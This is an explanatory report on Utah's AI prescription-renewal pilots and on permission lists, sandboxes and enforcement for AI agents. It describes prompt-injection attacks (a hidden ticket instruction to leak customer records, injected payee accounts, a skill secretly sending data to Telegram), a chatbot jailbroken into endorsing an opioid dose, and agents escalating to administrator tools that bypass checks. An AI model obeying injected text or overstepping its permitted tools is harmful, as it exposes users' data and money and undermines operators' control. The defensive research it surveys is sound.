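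The doctor's approval is a good answer only for the first phase. After that, the case for the pilot depends on whether the agent's own assessment is good enough, which is in dispute. The board was comparing the agent with a careful doctor, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out that in ordinary practice a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests without looking closely at recent test results. Some of these refills get less scrutiny than the agent's interview provides.

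The two sides have since set up a joint working group. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

### Health records

A related dispute was about which patient data the agent can see. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected. A full health record also shows test results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, and notes from a doctor who stopped a drug while the prescription stayed active. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make access to such records a condition of renewal.

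It could have required either the records or a free video visit with a clinician, but instead it made Doctronic recommend both on a patient's first or second visit and record the reason if the patient declines. One concern was access, since by one estimate 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and they may gain the most from the service. Many other refills happen without full records. A Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without contacting the prescriber, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed.

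The office acknowledges that this comparison is imperfect. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. Missing records also matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's agent handles.

Its main reply was that the list had already removed the drugs for which records matter most. This seems too generous to the list. The same memorandum names metformin and statins as drugs for which blood test results are relevant, and Schedule C contains metformin and five statins. The list leaves out some of the worst cases, but it doesn't replace the missing information for the drugs that remain.

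The office then went on to propose conditions for several listed drugs:

| Drug | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for heart rhythm | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, new painkillers and planned procedures before each refill, and escalate on any "yes". First fill of 30 days, a doctor's visit at about day 90 and review twice a year, with current laboratory results on file |
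| Steroids such as prednisone | No automatic renewal of short courses. For long-term prednisone, a doctor's visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, for blood pressure | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90 |

These conditions add monitoring and referral rules to bare drug names, making the entries much more like Alabama's strep protocol. But the office worked drug by drug, in response to public comments from members of the medical and pharmacy boards, and this leaves gaps. The memorandum doesn't mention ticagrelor or hydrochlorothiazide, though both are on the list. Ticagrelor prevents clots in much the same way as clopidogrel, and hydrochlorothiazide is a close relative of chlorthalidone. A hospital committee that reviews whole classes of drugs together would be less likely to make such omissions.

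Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In the memorandum, the office also proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, which would give the company more reason to keep its drug list narrow.

### A chatbot and an opioid

Testers have also attacked Doctronic's technology, getting the company's public chatbot to endorse a dangerous opioid dose. The drug wasn't on the renewal list, so the mistake could not lawfully have become a prescription through the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that a third-party report found potential vulnerabilities to adversarial use, but says hard stops prevent the unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances.

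A permission list works well for this kind of restriction, provided that it is enforced outside the model. The agreement requires Doctronic to keep to the list but doesn't describe the code that enforces it.

The list gives less protection in two other cases. It covers only prescriptions, so it doesn't stop a chatbot from advising someone to take too much of a drug they already have at home. It also doesn't help when the drug is permitted. Someone who can talk a model into endorsing an opioid dose might also talk it into renewing a listed drug when it should have called a doctor. The office judged that the guardrails substantially limit the risk to "typical users", which is less reassuring about patients determined to get around them.

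### What has changed since launch

The list has barely changed. The State of Utah slides report that one drug, presumably flecainide, was removed, and Fierce Healthcare gives the total as 191. The slides also report stronger health record requirements, clearer liability terms and a clarified process for certain drugs.

Matt Pavelle, co-CEO of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company had been "very conservative" and had deliberately left all injectables off the list. Once the system has proved safe, he hopes to add more drugs, including diabetes drugs and GLP-1s, which are used for diabetes and weight loss.

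The agent could also approve more renewals without any new entries in Schedule C. Adam Oskowitz, the other chief executive, said that the company can "tune the system" in response to the overly cautious escalations. In the example of 1,000 requests, approving all 87 of them would raise renewals by 12%, from 720 to 807. Tuning would probably remove some necessary escalations too, because it would be hard to remove only the unnecessary ones. The state seems alert to this. In its data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" for a new system and says of reducing it that "we aren't rushing to see that happen."

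The state has also started an independent evaluation of the reported data, but no findings seem to be public yet. Independent findings would be valuable because almost everything known about the agent's accuracy comes from doctors who work with Doctronic.

The twelve-month agreement was due to end on 24 October 2026, but its terms allow one extension of up to a year. It is unclear whether the state granted one. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still included Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October. It is also unclear whether doctors have stopped reviewing renewals before they go out.

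### More agents, and wider permissions

Utah has meanwhile approved other agents, including one from Legion Health that may renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce requires it to hand the patient over to a human clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks.

Nolla Health's agent goes further, because it can issue first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the agent treats adults with acne, excluding severe cases, and uses only treatments applied to the skin. According to the company, the agent uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data to choose from preapproved pathways, and can't improvise a treatment.

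| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted action | Renew listed drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Start or renew acne treatments for the skin |
| Review before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Review of every case after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients |
| Later review | 5 to 10% monthly | Random monthly sample | Weekly sample |
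| Agreement with doctors needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | No figure reported |

Legion's pass marks are a clear improvement on Doctronic's agreement, which includes the rate of agreement with doctors as a benchmark but sets no minimum. If the state applied Legion's standard to Doctronic's early data, the 91% figure would fail by a wide margin, and even the more generous 97% would fall just short.

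In October, the state added two more pilots, neither of which had begun. August AI's agent will authorise routine refills, and Expect Fitness's will design pelvic floor exercise plans for women. The new pilots could eventually provide medication and care plans without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). The state also plans to use outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

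Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, thinks most of the drugs on Doctronic's list are low risk and worries more about this kind of expansion. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she warns that people say yes to one use of AI and "pretty quickly" end up with far more of it than they had planned. In January, Utah assured people that Doctronic's AI would not issue new prescriptions. By October, another company's AI had permission to issue them, though only for a narrow and fairly safe group of treatments.

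### Collaborative practice for an AI

The state hasn't decided how to govern these agents once the pilots end, but the State of Utah slides list four options. The state could license an AI somewhat as it licenses a physician, after training and a "digital residency". It could require evidence from structured clinical trials. It could oversee each model throughout its life, watching for drift and bad outcomes. Or it could have the AI work under a physician's oversight, as a pharmacist does in collaborative practice.

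Collaborative practice would fit the agent's current work well, since both involve a list of drugs and a duty to refer difficult cases. But if Utah copied Alabama's version, Doctronic would have to change quite a lot. Utah's agreement protects doctors named on the agent's renewals even though they never deal with the patient, whereas Alabama usually expects the physician to have examined the patient recently. Doctronic's doctors would also have to review a much larger share of cases than the 5 to 10% planned for the third phase.

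## How much does one entry on the list allow?

Doctronic's list has 192 entries and the support agent's has four, but the support agent's list is broader in what it allows. Doctronic's agent can renew only drugs that a patient already takes, whereas the support agent can email anything to anyone.

If the four entries cover the sets of actions W₁ to W₄, the list permits their union, W = W₁ ∪ W₂ ∪ W₃ ∪ W₄. W is at least as large as the largest of the four sets, however narrow the other three are. An operator can therefore learn very little about the risk from the number of entries.

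### Tightening one entry

Suppose an attacker opens a ticket with a hidden instruction to email customer records to an outside address. A whitelist entry that allows email without further restrictions would let the agent send them.

The shop could limit the recipient to the customer on the ticket. The enforcement point would look up the address in the customer's account and refuse any other. This would block emails to outsiders and unrelated customers, but it wouldn't prevent every leak. An attacker with an account could be the customer on the ticket, and the agent could still send them someone else's record. The shop would also have to tie every ticket to a verified account, and the agent could no longer write to the delivery company about a lost parcel.

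A fixed template is much stricter. The agent picks one of, say, 20 approved messages, and software fills in the name, order number and refund amount from that customer's own record. The model writes none of the text, so it can't include another customer's data or a link to a fake login page. The agent can still pick the wrong message, such as one confirming a refund that nobody has issued. This restriction also has the biggest drawbacks. Someone has to write the 20 messages and keep them up to date, and a person has to answer every ticket that none of them fits. The shop also gives up much of what it wanted a language model for. If it adds a free-text field to regain some of that, the model can leak another customer's data again.

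A limit of three emails per ticket per day stops the agent from flooding a customer. The enforcement point has to keep a count that survives restarts. Some customers with complicated problems will need a fourth email. An attacker who opens a hundred tickets can still get the agent to send 300 emails a day, so the shop would want an overall cap as well.

With all these limits in place, the agent can send 20 + 20² + 20³ = 8,420 different sequences of one to three emails on a ticket in a day. Without them, even a single email could have an astronomical number of possible texts. The list has four entries in both cases. Systems such as ToolGuardian can enforce limits of this kind.

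### How coding agents match commands

The support agent's functions are easy to limit because a programmer wrote each one for a single job. Coding agents, which write and test software, do much of their work through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. A shell can reach nearly everything on a computer, so an entry has to specify which commands it covers. Coding agents mostly check a command against an entry by comparing their text.

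Claude Code, Codex and Docker's agent all let users write rules that allow an action, make the agent ask first, or block it. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, OpenAI's *Rules* for Codex and Docker's *Permissions*.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Docker's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a shell rule compares | The command's text, with wildcards | The first words of the command | The command's text, with wildcards |
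| Block and allow rules both match | Block | Block | Block |
| Ask and allow rules both match | Ask | Ask | Allow |
| No rule matches | Depends on the permission mode | The sandbox and approval settings apply | Depends on the safety mode |

The behavior in the third row could easily surprise a developer. A developer might allow every command of git, a program that records versions of code, but add a rule that the agent must ask before publishing any code. Claude Code and Codex would ask, but Docker's agent would publish without asking because it checks allow rules first.

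In Claude Code's manual mode, an action that no rule covers usually leads to a prompt, so an allow rule mainly saves the user a question. Another mode never prompts and refuses such actions instead, so its rules work much more like a true permission list. Even then, the user doesn't write the whole list, because Claude Code has a built-in set of commands that it treats as read-only and normally runs without asking. Users can't edit this set, but they can add rules to block commands in it.

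Small differences in wording can greatly change how much an entry allows. In Claude Code, where an asterisk stands for any text, `git log *` allows only viewing git's history, while `git *` allows everything git can do.

People can also join several commands on one line. Claude Code splits the line and requires permission for every part, so allowing a harmless command doesn't also allow a harmful one joined to it. Codex splits only simple lines and treats anything more complex as a single command, which a narrow allow rule won't match.

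Limits on arguments are harder to write for a shell than for the support agent's email function. Anthropic calls shell patterns that try to limit arguments "fragile". For example, a rule meant to let a download program reach only the code-hosting site GitHub fails to match if the agent puts an option before the address or uses a different protocol. A mismatch in an allow rule gives the user an unnecessary prompt, but a mismatch in a block rule lets the command through unless something else stops it. Anthropic therefore warns that a block or ask rule covers the usual form of a command and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for permission over prohibition applies here to individual rules.

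Docker's agent has a restricted mode for unattended work that runs actions labelled safe and refuses all others unless the user has written a rule allowing them. Docker describes this mode as "defense in depth against unwanted tool calls, not a security boundary" and recommends a sandbox for real isolation.

People disagree about which commands are safe, which is one reason for caution. Docker's sample configuration for a "safe shell agent" allows a standard file-search program with any options. Some of those options delete files or run other programs, so Anthropic doesn't allow a general allow rule in Claude Code to approve them.

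Narrow rules are still useful. OpenAI (2026) describes running Codex internally with rules that let the agent view proposed code changes and inspect running systems but don't cover changing them. OpenAI combines these rules with a sandbox and limits on network access.

### Entries that can do almost anything

An interpreter, such as Python's, runs whatever code it receives. An entry that allows the Python interpreter with any input lets the agent write and run a program that reads files, deletes them or contacts a server, as far as the user's own account permits. Other entries, such as those for reading files and running tests, then add little because the agent could already do these things through Python. Block rules don't help much either, because a rule against the usual deletion command doesn't match a Python program that deletes files itself.

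Package managers, which install software written by other people, raise the same problem because many can also run what they install. Tools made to start other programs in a prepared environment raise it too. Anthropic recommends a separate entry for each program that such a tool is allowed to start.

Medicine doesn't have this problem in the same form. A careless formulary entry for amoxicillin may let a doctor give it to the wrong patient, but the doctor can't use that entry to give morphine.

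Broad entries like these are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for the shell by June 2026. It adds that 5% allow any command and another 43% have interpreter rules that are "essentially equivalent in practice". It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule, so the combined share of active users is either 48% or about 24%. Anthropic published these figures while arguing for a replacement for such rules, but even the lower share is high.

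People seem to write broad rules mostly because narrow ones are tiresome. *Stop asking me* (2026) describes a developer who tried about eighty narrow patterns for Claude Code, kept getting prompts, and replaced them with general access to the shell, which made the list far shorter and far more permissive. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing* reproduces an instructor's settings, which allow every shell command except about twenty disastrous ones. The instructor relies on saving work elsewhere and reviewing changes, and tells students not to start with these settings.

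Anthropic and OpenAI both now try to steer users away from such entries. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions. The mode ignores allow rules for shells, interpreters and package managers' run commands so that they can't bypass the review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* concedes that any list of such rules "will inevitably be incomplete". OpenAI's Codex can suggest rules for the user to approve, and a code change titled *chore(core) Restrict model-suggested rules (#11671)* stops it from suggesting rules for bare interpreters, shells or git. Codex still applies users' existing rules, however broad they are.

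### Allowlists on ordinary computers

Security staff faced this problem long before AI agents. Application allowlisting lets a computer run only programs on an approved list, mainly to keep out malicious software. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) sets out the advice of NIST, the American standards agency.

Much of the guide is about how to identify a program. A file name alone is too weak, because an attacker can give a malicious file the name of a trusted one. Identifying a program by its folder is also weak unless only administrators can add files there. The guide generally recommends combining the publisher's digital signature with a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

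More precise entries take more work to maintain here too. Every software update changes the hash, so someone has to update the list or the new version won't run. A rule that allows software by publisher needs less upkeep, but it allows everything the publisher has signed, including old versions with known flaws. The guide recommends assigning dedicated staff to maintain the list and starting in a monitoring mode, which only records what the list would have blocked. It describes allowlisting as most practical on centrally managed computers that do consistent work. The support agent fits that description much better than a coding agent does.

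Even a perfect fingerprint only identifies the program and can't show what someone will do with it. Microsoft's *Security considerations for AppLocker* explains that AppLocker, an allowlisting tool built into Windows, doesn't control a program's behaviour after launch, and that an allowed program may be able to start others that the rules would have blocked. Attackers have used this extensively, running their code through trusted programs already on the computer so that they don't need to bring their own software.

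Microsoft responded by publishing a list of legitimate programs that organisations should block unless they need them. *Windows Defender Application Control* (2022) reports that Microsoft compiled the May 2022 version with help from security researchers, and Microsoft's *Application Control for Windows* still links to a page on programs that can bypass its controls. In effect, the permission list needed a deny list to patch it, and a deny list blocks only the programs that someone has already identified.

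Interpreters are particularly difficult to handle. Sedgewick and colleagues note that some allowlisting products can't judge individual scripts and can only block a whole scripting language, generally by blocking its interpreter. MITRE's *Execution Prevention*, part of a widely used catalogue of attacks and defences, advises blocking Python where nobody needs it. The support agent's shop can easily follow this advice, but it is usually impractical for a coding agent because running code is a large part of its job.

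### Bundles of permissions

An operator can also add many actions at once without seeing them. Claude Code, for example, accepts a single rule that allows every tool on a connected server, including any that the server's owner adds later. Agent skills are another kind of bundle. Each contains written instructions, and often scripts, for a task such as reviewing code.

In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 68,312 distinct skills from public marketplaces and found that 6,590 of them, or 9.6%, did more than the user's task called for. One skill recorded how long its user spent on focused work and charted it. Its instructions for producing the chart also told the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with details of the computer, its network settings and the user's command history.

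SkillScope first looks for actions that don't clearly fit the skill's declared purpose. It then generates user requests that would trigger each one, and runs the skill with and without that action. A language model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the task still succeeds without it. An action counts as over-privileged if it is of a sensitive type, such as reading private data, sending data out or running commands, and is either unauthorised or unnecessary. Whether an action is over-privileged therefore depends on the request. For example, sending a report to Telegram is fine if the user asked for that.

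The 9.6% figure seems fairly reliable as a measure of excess, but it doesn't estimate how many skills are malicious, since a careless developer can easily include an unnecessary step. In a test on 200 hand-labelled skills, SkillScope caught 95 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flagged 6 of the 100 good ones. That error rate could produce thousands of false alarms in a marketplace where most skills are good, so Wu and colleagues also checked 300 of the flagged skills by hand. They estimated that about 94% of the flags were correct, which would leave roughly 6,200 correctly flagged skills.

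Of the 6,590 skills, 5,541 had the problem in their written instructions, 1,498 had it in their code, and 449 had it in both. Someone who reviewed only the code would miss most of these skills.

The study's test for authorisation, which covers an action's operation, data source, destination and side effects, also works well as a checklist for entries. The support agent's bare email entry fixes only the operation. Limiting the recipient fixes the destination, and the template fixes the data source.

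SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that the excessive action runs only when the user's request calls for it. In tests, this cut the cases in which a task triggered an excessive action by 89%, from 472 to 54, and all the legitimate tasks still worked. But the new conditions consist partly of written instructions that the agent's model has to follow, so they are more like a sentence in the prompt than a check by an enforcement point. Some of the remaining 54 cases occurred because the agent missed these instructions.

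### What a sandbox adds

A sandbox makes a broad entry much less dangerous. The operating system enforces the sandbox's restrictions, and in Claude Code they also apply to every script and program that a shell command starts. The agent can write any Python program, but the program can reach only certain files and sites. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that with limits on both files and network access, "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated".

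Strict sandbox settings can limit the damage malicious code does. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's sandbox by default has no network access, lets the agent write only within its workspace, and makes the folder with the project's version history read-only. Malicious code could still damage the current files, but it would have a hard time sending them anywhere or destroying the saved versions.

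But many tasks need the network, for instance to install software. Anthropic is more cautious in its documentation than in its article, and warns that any sandbox with outgoing network access can still leak data the agent can read. Claude Code limits this with a list of approved sites, but the filter checks the name of the site and doesn't inspect what the agent sends there. An entry that lets the agent download a library from a site such as GitHub, where anyone can open an account, may also let it upload private files there.

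A sandbox may also cover less than its user assumes. Claude Code's shell sandbox doesn't apply to the agent's built-in file tools or to connected servers. The University of Vermont tells its users that permission rules govern those file tools, so protecting a folder may take both a permission rule and a sandbox restriction. In Codex, an allow rule takes a command out of the sandbox, which adds to the risk of a broad allow rule.

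The support agent's sandbox has to permit a connection to the mail server, so the shop still needs limits on the email entry itself.

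## How much harm do enforced lists prevent in tests, and at what cost?

Researchers have tested limits like those on the support agent's email entry against simulated attackers. Lists enforced in code stop nearly all standard prompt injection attacks, and agents using the better systems finish almost as many tasks as they do without a list. The lists are much less effective against attacks that unfold over many steps, and few tests run an agent for more than one task.

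### How the benchmarks keep score

Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates banking, travel booking, workplace chat, and an office with email, calendars and files. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and a message the agent reads contains an instruction to send money to someone else. Software then checks the simulated accounts to determine what the agent did.

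The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) defines utility under attack as the share in which the agent completes the user's task. Clean utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Any one of these measures can mislead on its own, because an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run.

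The attack success rate also depends on the model, which makes it an awkward measure of a list's effect. In a banking test in *aiAuthZ* (2026), two current models resisted all 20 attacks with no defence, so a strict permission list could not lower the rate further. The list still reduced clean utility from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by removing the model's resistance from the test. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserts the attacker's call directly, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. This is much closer to the situation the guarantee is meant to cover. Even then, some attacks fail without any defence because they need data the agent hasn't fetched yet.

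### A list that can't widen unnoticed

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a new permission list for each task. The model reads the user's request and the available tools, then writes rules that each name a tool and set conditions on its arguments. An enforcement point applies these rules.

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to post a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes allowing the tools needed for this. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits the posting tool to that name. One of the recent messages then tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. No rule allows sending email, so the call fails, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

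The model that updates the policy also reads the injected message, which could lead it to allow email. Progent therefore checks each update with a solver, a program that can settle certain logical questions exactly. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the new policy P′ allows nothing that P didn't, and it takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval. Lowering the support agent's refund limit from $50 to $40 would take effect at once. Lowering it to $40 while letting the agent email one more address would need approval, because the new policy allows a call that the old one blocked.

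With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task completion stayed about the same on both.

The solver contributed little to these results. Shi and colleagues ran the main tests with a setting that approves every expansion, to simulate a careless user. The first policy alone, never updated, cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%, which accounts for 37.4 of the 38.9 percentage points of reduction. Updating the policy during the task accounts for the rest. The solver is useful because it provides the guarantee and limits how often the user has to make a decision, since only 6% of updates were expansions that needed one.

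When a person reviewed the policies, attack success fell to 0%, but Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer would never allow payments to just anyone and would reject a malicious address. The result shows what a good reviewer could achieve, but real users may be closer to those who approve 93% of prompts.

Progent also reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, which was already fairly resistant, from 6.8% to 0.5%.

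### A plan made before the agent reads anything

An attacker can sometimes do harm using a tool that's already on the list. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay $100 to the company named in a bill, while injected text supplies a different account. The tool and the amount are the same, so a list of tool names would allow either payment. This weakness is probably widespread, because *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that the agent frameworks it audited control which tools an agent can see but don't authorise each call by default.

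*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) is designed around this attack. Before the agent reads any outside material, a separate model turns the user's request into a typed plan, with fixed fields that code can check. For each tool, the plan states what kind of effect it may have, how many times the agent may use it, and where each argument must come from. For example, the plan may require a recipient to match the name in the request exactly, or to appear in the output of a particular earlier call, such as the one that reads the bill. The agent can choose harmless arguments freely.

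Code then checks every call against the plan, including whether the task has reached the right stage for that call. Making a payment uses up the permission for it, so the agent can't make it twice. If the agent needs something the plan left out, another isolated model decides whether to add it.

The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3-max.

| Benchmark | Kind of attack | Attack success without and with ToolFence | Clean utility without and with ToolFence |
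|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Instructions in material the agent reads | 21.2%, 0.0% | 66.3%, 64.3% |
| ASB | Injected instructions and false memories | 40.2%, 4.2% | 71.5%, 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Instructions in tool descriptions | 38.1%, 6.1% | 67.2%, 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Attacks spread over a long task | 76.3%, 29.4% | 62.4%, 61.1% |

Under attack on AgentDojo, the agent finished more tasks with ToolFence (62.1%) than without it (55.2%), because the agent returns to its original task after a call is blocked. ToolFence increased the average running time from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds.

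Other defences also did well against these attacks but had greater drawbacks. Tool Filter, in which a model picks the tools for a task and removes the rest, cut attack success on AgentDojo to 1.5%, but clean utility fell to 48.3% because a missing tool can make a task impossible. CaMeL, which tracks where data came from, stopped every attack, but clean utility fell to 43.1% and it took 81.7 seconds on average.

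The AgentLAB result is the most worrying. The attackers in that test scatter instructions across several records to make the harmful action look like a necessary step in the work. The reviewing model may then approve a permission that is too broad, so part of the remaining risk comes from ToolFence's own procedure for exceptions.

### Which checks do the work

Li and colleagues also removed parts of ToolFence one at a time. They did this on ASB with a different model, Llama 3.3.

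| Configuration | Attack success | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% |
| No check on where arguments come from | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| No additions to the plan during the task | 4.8% | 35.8% |
| No plan; a model judges every call | 7.0% | 42.0% |

Attacks succeeded almost five times as often without the argument checks. This is good evidence for narrow entries that fix, for example, an email's recipient as well as the function. Adding entries during the task did not improve safety, but without these additions the agent finished fewer tasks than an undefended one. A fixed list can therefore be safe but leave out actions the agent needs.

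The best evidence for the list itself is therefore Progent's 2.5% with its first policy and ToolFence's 4.8% with no additions. But both results come from lists tailored to each task, and ToolFence's list includes checks on data sources, stages and repeat use that most real lists lack. Changing the list as the agent works accounts for Progent's further drop to 1.0% and for the rise in ToolFence's utility under attack from 35.8% to 44.3%.

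In the last row of the table, a language model that simply judged every call came close to ToolFence's attack success rate, but it took twice as long and offers no guarantee.

Li and colleagues also collected 285 unauthorised calls and found that checking tool names alone would have let through 89% of them. With every check in place, five (1.75%) got through. But they had themselves added two kinds of violation to the collection, calls at the wrong stage and repeats of a call the agent had already used up. The stage and repeat checks caught 113 calls each. Without these 226, checking tool names alone would have blocked 31 of the remaining 59, or slightly more than half. That is still poor, but the 89% mostly reflects how many violations of each kind were in the collection.

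All five calls that got through came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Checking where a value came from can't help when the user has supplied the wrong value.

### Finding the smallest set of permissions

Progent and ToolFence rely on a language model to decide what a task needs. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) makes more use of the permissions that online services already define. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited permissions called scopes. Some scopes contain others. For example, permission to manage a calendar usually includes permission to read it.

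MiniScope uses this containment to arrange tool calls into a hierarchy of permission groups, then searches for the smallest set of permissions that covers the task. If several sets would work, it gives each permission a weight and looks for the set with the lowest total weight by solving an integer program, a type of optimisation problem in which each permission is either granted or not. This is meant to enforce least privilege without constantly asking the user for confirmation.

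However, there isn't always a single smallest set of permissions. An agent that needs a phone number might find it in either the user's contacts or their email. Neither permission contains the other, so the choice depends on which has the lower assigned cost. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether its minimum-cost solution is unique. A hospital formulary committee faces a similar choice between drugs with different side effects, but its members have to argue for their ranking.

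### Telling the model its list

An operator could write the list into the prompt instead of enforcing it in code. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works when nobody is attacking. They gave seven models 720 requests in eight areas, such as banking and healthcare, with six tools in each area. They divided the number of tools each model called by the smallest number that the request literally required.

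Without a list, every model called more tools than it needed, from an average of 1.18 times as many for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 times as many for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Vague requests caused most of the excess. When a user asked for an update on their finances, one agent fetched the current account balance, savings balance, recent transactions, cards and full account details.

The benchmark counts only the current account balance as necessary there, which is very strict, since many people would also want to know about their savings. Even so, annotators who put themselves in the user's place judged 71.2% of 340 extra calls unwanted and 11.8% wanted.

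Zhang and colleagues then put the exact list of necessary tools in the prompt and told the models to use no others. The ratio fell to 0.96, and the models still called 95% of the tools they needed. A general instruction to access as little data as possible worked less well. The ratio was 1.18, and the models called 86% of the necessary tools. So when the model is cooperative, the task is short and there is no attacker, putting the list in the prompt works almost as well as enforcing it.

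Enforcement is needed outside those conditions. Injected text can lead an agent to disregard an instruction, but a check in code still applies. Long tasks are also a problem, because agents often summarise their earlier work to save space. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which these summaries kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. It also cites a study of the instruction files that people write for agents, in which 84 to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the surrounding software.

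Enforcement can't make up for a list that permits too many tools, though. When Zhang and colleagues added unnecessary tools to the permitted ones, the models' extra calls rose roughly in proportion. An enforcement point would have allowed those calls.

### When agents reach for more power

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the 544-scenario test mentioned earlier, in which 6 of 11 agents often chose needlessly powerful tools. Each scenario offers six tools that can all complete the task, three with narrow powers and three with broad ones. The narrow tools return a temporary error the first time the agent calls them. An agent fails if it uses a broad tool while it still has a narrow one left to try.

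In one case, a user asks an agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent tries the normal enrolment tool and gets a message to retry because the service is briefly unreachable. It instead uses an administrator's tool that forces the entry through and bypasses the university's checks.

Failure rates ranged from about 3% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Errors made some agents much less careful. GPT-5.2 used a broad tool first in only 5 scenarios, but it turned to one in 13 scenarios after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. Newer models may do better, but an operator can't assume that an agent that normally behaves well will do so during an outage.

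Yang and colleagues found that ordinary safety training didn't reliably reduce models' use of needlessly powerful tools. It cut one Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of such tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Learning to refuse harmful requests is apparently quite different from learning restraint on harmless ones. Telling models to prefer narrow tools and to retry before escalating did help, but it helped less once tools began to fail.

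Training aimed directly at the problem worked better. Yang and colleagues first showed models examples of careful tool choice, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded finishing with narrow tools and penalised turning to broad ones too early. Qwen3-8B's failure rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on tests of general ability. Part of the gain may be specific to the test. In training, as in the test, the narrow tools failed on the first call and worked on the second, so a model could do well by learning to try again.

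A permission list would have worked even better than the training. Every narrow tool was sufficient, so an operator could have left the broad tools off the list and reduced the failure rate to zero for all eleven models. The training is more useful when some tasks need a broad tool and the list has to include it.

### What the tests miss

The tests of Progent and ToolFence assume that the user's request is honest, so it is safe to build a permission list from that request. The support agent's tasks arrive as tickets from strangers, so if a model wrote a new list for each ticket, an attacker could ask for the permissions they wanted. The shop is probably better off with a fixed list written by its own staff, but Progent's and ToolFence's main results don't cover such lists.

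Attackers in these benchmarks also mostly repeat known attacks. ToolFence's figure for AgentDojo is an average over six ready-made styles of injection, and even AgentLAB's more elaborate attacks don't adapt to the defence as it runs. However, Shi and colleagues tested three attacks designed against Progent, including one that tells the model to permit the attacker's tools, which raised attack success only slightly.

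*Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) reports stronger attacks, aimed at the agent's planning, that succeeded 50.7% of the time against GPT-5.5 on AgentDojo tasks without enforcement. With enforcement, the success rate for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku together was 2.5%. Grok-4's rate fell only from 76.8% to 47.3%, which the paper treats as an anomaly. If enforcement had blocked the harmful calls regardless of the model, all three models should have had low rates, so the policy may well have permitted some of the harmful calls Grok-4 made.

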